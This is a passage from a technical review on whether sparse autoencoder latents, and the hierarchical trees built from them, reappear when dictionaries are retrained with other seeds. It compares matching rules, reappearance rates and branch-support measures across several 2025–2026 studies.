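Comparing the result with null data helps because the same preference then affects both the real and the null data. In 2010 von Luxburg was lukewarm about this comparison because she had found that it often made no difference, though she had not studied this thoroughly. It later changed the answer in four of five datasets with M3C, which is a reason to take it more seriously. How much it helps depends on the null data. Reference tables with independent genes would have made the glioblastoma heat map look far more impressive than it was. Choosing the right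 null is even harder for a neural network, because the text and the architecture can both produce structure without any training.

The theory applies when the true number of clusters is around ten, not a hundred, and von Luxburg calls the choice between 100 and 105 clusters a "pretty useless" question in any case. The number of clusters is small enough in the biological work, but researchers cannot take this for granted with SAEs, because a tree of latents may have thousands of branches.

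Each of these methods also requires items that can be matched across resamples, because it counts how often the same items group together. A tumour keeps its label in every resample, and so does a latent if the researcher resamples only the text and leaves the SAE alone. But if she retrains the SAE from another seed, latent 17 in the new dictionary has no particular relation to latent 17 in the old one. She has to work out which latents correspond, and whether some have no counterpart, before she can compute the support for any branch.

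## Do the same features come back when the dictionary is retrained?

A tree of latents cannot be more reproducible than the latents in it. If half of them have no counterpart after a researcher retrains the SAE from another seed, the branches that contained them cannot come back intact, however good the clustering method is. Published estimates of the share of latents that come back range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because the dictionaries differ and partly because studies use different rules for deciding that two latents are the same.

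### Matching latents between dictionaries

Since a latent's position in the dictionary means nothing, researchers pair latents by content, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. Best-match pairing gives each latent in the first dictionary its most similar latent in the second, even if another latent has the same partner. One-to-one pairing uses each latent only once and maximizes the total similarity of the pairs, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. Suppose the first dictionary has latents A1 and A2, the second has B1 and B2, and the cosines are these (the numbers are invented):

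| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Best-match pairing matches both A1 and A2 to B1. One-to-one pairing selects A1–B1 and A2–B2 because their total similarity is 1.25, compared with 1.00 for the alternative, but B2 is a poor match for A2. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, both latents reappear under the first rule, but only A1 does under the second. This can happen when one dictionary has two narrow latents where the other has a single broad one.

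In practice, the two rules match mostly the same latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of matched latents in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found a Jaccard index (the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union) of 0.978.

The customary cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, and found that no pair reached 0.7. The exact value is still a convention. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 and 0.4 for those on Gemma 2 2B, based on exploratory analysis,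 so a latent whose best match has a cosine of 0.5 would count as new in GPT-2 but not in Gemma.

A larger difference comes from the encoder, the weights that determine when a latent is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both match those of the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applies both a loose and a strict rule to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, for the same dictionaries, 48% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict test.

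### How much two seeds have in common

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed. By the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

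The share of latents without a match fell slowly as seeds were added. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, which suggests that each further seed would still produce some latents not found with the others.

Some of these orphans are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted the latent's activity. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A single dictionary therefore misses features that people could understand. This is a problem for anyone hoping to list every feature in a model and then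 verify, for example, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose trace this hope to earlier safety work.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may therefore agree partly because they began with the same weights, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the model than it appears.

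### The reappearance rate

A comparison of two SAEs shows how many latents match, but not whether the same latents match every time. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this by training 96 Top-K SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, kept 64 of them active per token ($k=64$), and learned from a billion tokens in the same order. They took one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for a match to each of its latents. The reappearance rate of latent $i$ is

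$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $N=95$, $e_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder vector in the anchor and $e_j^{(s)}$ is the $j$th decoder vector in SAE number $s$. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 SAEs has a rate of 0.80. This is Felsenstein's branch support applied to a single latent, with retraining in place of resampling. Because all the SAEs saw the same text, the rate does not show what would happen with another sample.

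The mean rate was about 0.75, but that average describes few latents well because the distribution has a high peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05. They give two slightly different counts for this setup, with 45% or 52% of the latents stable and 8% or 10% unstable. The remaining latents, roughly 40%, are spread between the peaks, and the comparisons below exclude them.

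To test whether the unstable latents matter, the team set some latents to zero and measured how much of the variance in GPT-2's activations the SAE still reconstructed. They also fed this reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token. The team removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents changed both measures only a little, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. Rarity does not explain this result, since the ratio more than makes up for the difference in frequency.

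However, these measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent active on one token in a million barely changes them, even if it is essential on that token. The masking test therefore does not show that an unstable latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour is safe to ignore.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. A typical automatic description of an unstable latent is 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words', and another is the same but with "wr". Stable latents include one for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, and one for words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions and some labelled examples, GPT-5 classified 100 new latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

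### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent can fail to reappear because the new dictionary has nothing in that region of the activation space, or because the new dictionary covers the region with different directions. Suppose one SAE has the decoder vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2).$$

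The vectors within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the largest cosine between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is 2/3, so with a threshold of 0.7 none of the latents counts as having reappeared.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in GPT-2 is of this kind. They found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable decoder vectors could approximate another SAE's unstable vectors almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions could. They also trained a linear classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder vectors, and it did about as well on a new SAE as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score of roughly 0.7 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

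The shared subspace is fairly large, which weakens the first of these results. The unstable vectors have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they really use) of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the same number of stable vectors. Two subspaces that each fill around 60% of a space must overlap, and even a random subspace of $r$ dimensions captures a fraction $r/768$ of a typical vector's squared length. The classifier is better evidence, because it could not have worked on a new SAE unless that SAE's unstable latents tended to lie in the same region.

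A simulation shows that the mechanism is possible. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Of these, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they spanned was much more similar across runs than expected by chance. They do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

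### Retraining at another width

A researcher who retrains an SAE may also change its width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* argues that no width gives the right list of features, because the units found at any width are not canonical. Canonical units would be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts).

To test whether a 768-latent SAE on GPT-2 was complete, the team added latents to it one at a time from a 1,536-latent SAE on the same layer. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, that latent carries information the smaller SAE lacks. The 657 latents with no match above 0.7 cosine similarity in the smaller SAE tended to improve it. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of about 0.3.

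To test atomicity, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE described each latent as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time. However, the parts explain only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors.

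Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report more encouraging results in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. This is compatible with the 657 new latents in GPT-2, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add many new ones.

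Where the two papers really conflict is over which latents are compounds. In the GPT-2 work, the latents of a large dictionary are combinations of those in a small one. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest dictionary as the atoms and those of smaller dictionaries as mixtures of them. For example, a latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded to data transformation, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise, which had separate latents at width 131,072. Each team writes one dictionary in terms of another, and the fact that this can be done does not settle which of the two is more basic. (Why broad latents split as the width grows is a question about the training objective.)

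### Why the results disagree

The smallest dictionary in this literature comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used an SAE with 15 latents to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's written working into types. After they retrained it with five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents matched between any two runs. Next to the other results, width looks like the main cause of instability:

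| Study | Activations from | Width | Latents matched in another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | reasoning model, by sentence | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
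| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The last two rows use the strict rule, which can only lower their figures. Peng and colleagues also raised $k$ from 32 to 64 for the widest of their three dictionaries, and they trained all three on the same number of vectors. The average latent was therefore active about 128 million times during training at width 512, but only 4 million times at width 32,768. Some of the drop from 91.8% to 54.5% may be due to each latent being active less often during training.

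The widest of the three Gemini dictionaries had the lowest percentage of matching latents but the highest number. From narrowest to widest, the dictionaries had 470, 3,564 and 17,856 matches.

Widening the dictionary can make features more or less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. The unstable share also varied with depth. In GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, it fell from 22% in layer 4 to 3% in layer 10.

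Sparsity has a more consistent effect. In GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 doubled the unstable share, from 5% to 12%, and Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap at higher $k$. Lim and colleagues went further with SAEs of 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of two other seeds:

| $k$ | Live latents | Stable, of all latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
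| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

At $k=256$ most latents were almost never active. This does not fully explain the collapse, because only about 16% of the live latents were stable.

Longer training makes latents more stable, up to a point. Between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 fell and then levelled off at around 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Lim and colleagues saw a larger change early on. Excluding latents that were rarely active or matched in only one of the other seeds, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

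Training length may also explain a sharp contradiction between published results. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of Pythia 70M. Fewer than 10% of the latents in their ordinary SAEs had a decoder match above 0.7, at every $k$ they tried from 40 to 320. Doubling the width seems unlikely to lower the share of matched latents from 64% to less than 10%, but a short training run could.

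### Predicting stability from one run

Retraining a large SAE many times takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability within a single run. They computed six statistics for each latent, such as how often it is active and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figure was 61% for activation frequency and 87% for all six statistics together.

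Isolated latents were less stable than latents in crowded regions, which surprised the team. They had reasoned that training would have to recover an isolated latent with every seed, but could settle on different directions in a crowded region. That expectation follows naturally from the subspace account of Gerasimov and colleagues.

A latent in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents are active on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. So the matches are real, at least in these models. The predictor also transferred from Pythia 70M to larger Pythia models with little loss, and to GPT-2 with somewhat more, once the team rescaled the statistics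 for the new model. It did not transfer well from an early stage of training to a late one.

This is mildly good news for trees, because clustering methods that look for dense groups of decoder vectors will tend to pick out latents that recur more often than the dictionary's average latent when the dictionary is retrained.

### The case for consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should report consistency across seeds alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Reconstruction improves automatically as $k$ grows, so it can't be used to find the best $k$, but in their simulations consistency fell when $k$ was too small or too large. They also point out that researchers share and reuse SAEs across projects, and that methods for steering a model or removing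 a bias rely on well-defined latents. If the latents depend on the seed, the results of those methods may too.

They measure consistency with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $n$ latents with decoder vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|},$$

where $M$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. It is the average cosine under the best pairing, ignoring signs. Top-K SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80, which Song and colleagues take as proof that high consistency is achievable. They had chosen the settings that gave the highest score, so 0.80 shows what careful tuning can do. It is also an average similarity and not a share of latents, so it does not directly contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%. In one pair of runs, 17% of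 the paired latents had a cosine below 0.58.

Similarity varied with how common a latent was, which the overall average does not show. Mean similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues warn that rewarding consistency could lead researchers to neglect rare features, including those for minority groups or unusual behaviours.

Studies disagree about whether Top-K or standard SAEs are more consistent when retrained. Song and colleagues found Top-K SAEs among the most consistent of seven types, and standard SAEs, which use ReLU and an activation penalty, much less consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-2, where 81% of the standard SAE's latents were stable, compared with 52% for Top-K at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose also found the standard type more stable on this measure. Part of the difference may arise because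 Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many rarely active latents with poor matches, which lower an average taken over the whole dictionary. In GPT-2, the standard SAE was more stable but explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for Top-K.

Other ways to make training more consistent also have drawbacks. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. The share of live latents that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%, and success at steering the model with a latent roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%. But about 90% of the latents died. With $k=40$, roughly 1,700 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose from at most 330 to about 600. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with fewer latents would give similar results, but they did not test this. Under the looser decoder rule, about half of the live latents matched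 with the penalty, a smaller share than Lim and colleagues found on the same model without one.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had fewer unstable latents than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed the activations about as well. During this training, some of the chosen latents drifted back towards lower reappearance rates, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

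Mutual feature regularization trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar latents. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence that the features are stable, because the training produced it. In the extreme case, using the same seed for every run would give perfect agreement without showing whether the features are stable.

### Could several dictionaries be equally right?

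Paulo and Belrose instead suggest treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activation space, without expecting a universal list of features. On this view, low overlap between two dictionaries need not be a defect, because both can still be good.

Song and colleagues' simulations support part of this. When they gave an SAE 160 latents to learn 80 true features, its latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but the latents from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With more latents than true features, each run learned a different set of accurate ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work by Bhalla and colleagues on concepts that occupy several dimensions. Many sets of directions can cover such a concept, and the loss need not favour any one of them.

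*PhysSAE* (2026) makes a similar claim about SAEs trained on neural networks that solve physics equations. The mean cosine similarity across seeds was only about 0.35, which the paper attributes to "different but equally valid decompositions". Its main evidence is a measure of how localized the latents' effects are, which stayed the same across retrained physics networks. This compares different networks, so it does not establish that SAEs with different seeds describe one network equally well.

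Mathematically, though, only one dictionary is possible under the right conditions. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem from sparse coding, which assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ features and that no two different combinations of at most $k$ features give the same sum. With enough varied data and perfect reconstruction, any two dictionaries are then identical except for the order and scale of their vectors. In a related result, Peng and colleagues prove that if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs in sufficient variety, a smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least $2K$ latents on some inputs.

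The condition on sums requires any $2k$ decoder vectors to be linearly independent, so $2k$ cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Activations in Pythia 70M have 512 dimensions, so the largest value for which the theorem could guarantee uniqueness is $k=256$, the setting at which Lim and colleagues saw stability collapse.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Real SAEs leave some of the activation unexplained, and no one can verify that a language model's activations are sparse sums of a fixed list of features. The theorem also requires a huge number of examples, $3\binom{16}{3}^2 = 940{,}800$ for 16 features with three active at a time. Song and colleagues' Top-K SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples, so the theorem requires more data than necessary, but it offers little reassurance about a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

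The results fit neither view completely. In GPT-2, about half of the latents return in nearly every run, which would be odd if the choice of directions were arbitrary. The unstable latents look more like the case Paulo and Belrose describe, in which different seeds divide a shared region differently. Even if each division is valid, a tree drawn from one of them contains leaves that another seed would replace. For that part of the tree, a claim about the network would have to be based on the shared region, not on the individual latents.

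## Do the groups and branches come back too?

No one appears to have retrained an SAE many times, redrawn its dendrogram each time and published how often each branch returns. The closest evidence is about looser groups of features, and it suggests that a core of each group returns while much of the rest changes.

The gap may exist partly because the biologists' methods don't carry over directly. Latents, unlike tumours, don't keep their identity from one resample to the next, so a researcher first has to decide what to treat as the same from run to run.

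### What to hold fixed

The option closest to the biologists' method is to match every SAE to one anchor dictionary, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for the reappearance rate. The anchor's latents take the place of the tumours, and an anchor latent with no match in a given run counts as missing from that run.

If each latent finds a match with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $m$ latents in a branch will find matches in a share $p^m$ of runs. At the match rates that Peng and colleagues measured, a branch of three would return complete in 77% of runs at width 512 and 16% at width 32,768. For a branch of ten, those shares would fall to about 43% and 0.2%. In practice, some latents return in nearly every run and others in almost none, so branches made of stable latents should return complete much more often than this.

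The choice of anchor also matters, because a branch that exists only in the other dictionaries never gets tested. This is easy to fix by using each run as the anchor in turn. Lim and colleagues averaged their main prediction result over three anchors.

Matching has to be one-to-one here, because two anchor latents that shared a partner would automatically fall in the same branch. But one-to-one matching hides partial matches. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) uses optimal transport, which can match one latent to several others. Each latent gets a weight equal to its average squared activation. The method then looks for the way to move one dictionary's weight onto the other with the least total mismatch, where mismatch is low between latents that are active on the same tokens. In a very small language model, 98.75% of the weight of one latent for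 family words ("mom", "dad", "my") went to a single latent in another SAE, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight, so the second latent evidently covered more than the first.

A researcher can avoid matching by clustering objects that exist outside the dictionary, such as tokens or documents. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for documents, though as a tool for exploring data and not as a stability test. It records which latents are active in each document, computes the Jaccard index for every pair of documents, and uses these values to cluster the documents. The documents stay the same when the SAE changes, so consensus clustering would work without modification. But the resulting tree describes documents rather than latents. Documents about football would probably be grouped together under almost any dictionary, so the tree could be very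 stable and still reveal little about how the latents are arranged.

Parts of the network can serve as fixed objects too. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) linked modules of a language model that support similar skills. They grouped the modules at several resolutions with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of nodes with many links among themselves, and combined the results by average-linkage clustering. This resembles a consensus matrix, but it only smooths out variation in the clustering, because the network and its modules never change. The groups also had limited practical value, since fine-tuning the modules tied to a skill gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of random modules.

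The third option is to compare subspaces. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the decoder vectors of a branch in each of two runs. If both subspaces have $r$ dimensions, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\|U^\top V\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $r/d$ for random ones in $d$ dimensions. In GPT-2, with $d=768$, chance gives 0.4% for a branch of three latents and 39% for a branch of 300, so the measure is most informative for small branches.

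Subspaces work well when different seeds divide the same region differently, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for many unstable latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also favours them, because SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B spread a concept such as the year over many latents that each cover part of the range. But a subspace has no branches, so comparing subspaces can show that the region for animals came back, but not whether "dog" is still closer to "cat" than to "horse".

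### The procedure for latents

With an anchor dictionary, the biologists' procedure becomes:

1. Train the anchor SAE, draw its dendrogram and list the branches to test.
2. Draw a new sample of texts by taking whole documents with replacement.
3. Train an SAE on this sample from a new seed, keeping the width, sparsity and length of training the same.
4. Match its latents one-to-one to the anchor's, and record which anchor latents have no match.
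5. Cluster the new latents with the same distance and linkage as before, then remove those without a match from the tree.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, perhaps 20 times, and fill in the consensus matrix, counting for each pair of anchor latents only the runs in which both have a match.
7. Compute the support for each listed branch, both among the runs that contain all its latents and over all runs.
8. Put null data through the same steps and compare the results.

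Whole documents are the right unit to resample in step 2 because tokens in the same document are related. But resampling texts captures only part of the variation. In the very small model, Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much more the SAEs disagreed on one topic than on another. The standard error of that measure was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of seeds. A few extra runs that change only the seed, or only the texts, would show which one a branch is sensitive to.

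The document bootstrap is also less reliable when events are rare. In one simulation, a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The same problem is likely with latents for rare behaviours.

Step 5 has a precedent in genetics. *Sparse Contextual Coupling Reshapes Diffusion Geometry in Multilayer Hypergraphs* (2026) drops a random 20% of genes, regroups the rest, and compares the new groups with the originals on the remaining genes. With latents, it is better to match by one kind of similarity and cluster by another. If all matches have a decoder cosine of at least 0.99, each latent lies within about 8° of its counterpart, so the angle between any two latents can change by at most about 16°. A tree built from the same decoder vectors will therefore reappear largely because the latents did.

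Clustering by co-activation is a more independent test. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents with identical decoder vectors can never be active together in some cases, while two with perpendicular decoder vectors can always be active together. Co-activation may also find better groups. The work on concept manifolds compared five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Activation coverage, the measure used to tell parents from children, separated the three concepts clearly, but decoder cosine did not. Nine latents is a small sample, though, and HDBSCAN did group the days of the week using decoder vectors, as described earlier.

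Reclustering can add noise of its own. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) points out that agglomerative clustering is greedy. It never undoes a merge, so a small change in an early merge can alter everything above it in the tree.

The null in step 8 has to be stricter than the simplest choice, which is to shuffle the matches so that each anchor latent is matched to a random latent in the new tree. Three random latents out of thousands almost never form a branch, so nearly any branch would pass against that null.

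### Two support values for one branch

Suppose the anchor has latents for "dog", "cat" and "horse" that form a branch, and the researcher retrains the SAE 20 times. All three latents reappear in 14 of the runs, and they form one branch in 13 of those. The support is $13/14 = 0.93$ among the runs where all three exist and $13/20 = 0.65$ over all runs. The table adds two other branches for comparison, and all the numbers are invented.

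| Branch | Runs with all three latents | Runs with the branch | Support where all exist | Support over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, horse | 14 | 13 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| rose, tulip, oak | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| three rare surnames | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The animal and plant branches have the same support over all runs, but for different reasons. The animal latents are sometimes missing, but they nearly always group together when present. The plant latents are always present, but the tree arranges them differently in a third of the runs. More stable training might therefore raise support for the animal branch, but it would not help the plant branch. If the researcher reported support only for runs where all three latents exist, the surname branch would look best, even though a new SAE would contain it only one time in ten.

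Anyone planning to build a monitor from a newly trained SAE should use 0.65, because that is how often the branch will be there. The 0.93 figure can support the claim that the network keeps these three animals close together, but with some caution, because the runs that produced all three latents may also be the ones that tend to group them. Monti and colleagues' consensus clustering does not have this problem, since the researcher leaves tumours out of runs at random, whereas a latent is missing because training did not produce it.

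Twenty runs are too few to estimate either rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 0.66 to 0.998 for 13 out of 14, and 0.41 to 0.85 for 13 out of 20. For the surnames, two successes out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.16.

Biologists have the same problem when they build a separate tree from each gene, because some genes lack data for some species. *New Methods to Calculate Concordance Factors for Phylogenomic Datasets* (Minh, Hahn and Lanfear, 2020) describes a measure that counts only "decisive" trees, roughly those with enough of the species to confirm or contradict the branch. This measure corresponds to the 0.93.

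Larger branches need a more forgiving measure. Even if each latent reappears in 95% of runs, a branch of 20 is complete in only about 36% of them, and ordinary support gives nothing for a near miss. Transfer support gives partial credit. It finds the branch in the new tree that is closest to the original and counts how many items would have to move to make the two equal. If $\delta$ is this number and $p$ the size of the branch (or of the rest of the tree, if that is smaller), the support from one run is

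$$1 - \frac{\delta}{p-1},$$

and the final value is the average over runs. If a different latent strays from a branch of 21 in every run, ordinary support is 0 and transfer support is 0.95. *Distribution and asymptotic behavior of the phylogenetic transfer distance* shows that, in large trees, the value is close to 0 when the data contain no signal. The measure also helps to identify the items that keep moving, which a researcher could then examine or drop.

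### Comparing whole trees

Branch support describes one branch at a time. To ask whether two trees agree overall, researchers use measures that can give very different answers. The earlier example with "north", "south", "western", "cowboy" and "horse" shows this well, because complete and single linkage differed only in where they put "western":

| Measure | Agreement between the two trees |
|---|---|
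| Cophenetic correlation | 0.72 |
| Robinson-Foulds distance | 2 out of a possible 6 |
| Adjusted Rand index, cut into two groups | 0.17 |
| Adjusted Rand index, cut into three groups | 1.00 |

The cophenetic distance between two items is the height at which they first join in a dendrogram. Correlating these distances across all pairs measures how similar two trees are. In a big tree, though, most pairs join near the top. With 1,000 latents in families of four, only 0.3% of pairs are in the same family, so the correlation can stay high even if many families change.

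"Cophenetic correlation" can also mean the correlation between a tree's joining heights and the distances used to build it. This version measures how faithfully the tree represents its own data, not whether the tree would come back. *Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain* (2025) reports this correlation for its trees of brain regions and tests stability separately with a bootstrap over 153 people. On average, regions in the same cluster stayed together in 68–82% of the resamples.

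The Robinson-Foulds distance counts the branches that appear in one tree but not the other. Here each tree has one such branch. One groups "western" with the two compass directions, and the other groups it with "cowboy" and "horse". The distance ignores heights, and moving a single item can change it a lot. In a tree that adds one latent at a time, moving the bottom latent to the top changes every branch. The distance can also miss differences, because phylogenetic software often ignores the position of the root when comparing trees. By that standard, the two trees in the example are identical.

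Chakerian and Holmes prefer a distance between trees that accounts for branch lengths. It is the length of the shortest path from one tree to the other, along which old branches shrink to nothing and new ones grow. They used it to see how individual genes affect a tree of patients, leaving out each of 16 genes in turn. The resulting trees fell into three groups, which showed that some genes had similar effects. Leaving out one source of text at a time would similarly show how each source affects a tree of latents.

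The adjusted Rand index compares two partitions, so it requires cutting the trees first. It is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E},$$

where $S$ is the number of pairs that are together in both partitions, $E$ is the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and $M$ is the average number of pairs that are together in each partition. With two groups in the example, $S=2$, $E=1.6$ and $M=4$, which gives 0.17. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. The gene networks mentioned above had median values of 0.59 to 0.69, which the paper calls moderate to strong.

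This index does not measure how the groups relate to one another in the tree, and the table shows how much it depends on the cut. It can also be high when the agreement is meaningless. *ChemoMAE* (2026), which groups the pixels in infrared images of old wood, sets the index to 1 when both partitions consist of a single cluster. Under that rule, two trees that each put everything in one group would get a perfect score.

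All of these measures need the same items in both trees, so they apply only to latents with a match. If only half of the latents match, even a perfect score describes only half of the dictionary. Simple counts are even less informative. Peng and colleagues found that 48.5% of the latents in one wide SAE had a match in every larger dictionary. The figure was 48.8% for an SAE with another seed, even though barely half of the latents in the two SAEs matched each other. The number of branches in a tree could likewise stay nearly the same while the branches change.

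### Groups that partly return

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than individual latents. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this so far in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They trained SAEs on the vectors that a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, uses to score possible next tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has one vector, so they could compare groups of tokens across SAEs without matching any latents.

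Each group came from a contrast between two tokens, such as "bug" and "insect". The team took the latents that most favour "bug" and collected the tokens those latents respond to most strongly, then did the same for "insect". They did this for 63 contrasts, using SAEs trained with three seeds at each of two widths. They then took the tokens that two SAEs had both put in a group and checked how many the third SAE also found.

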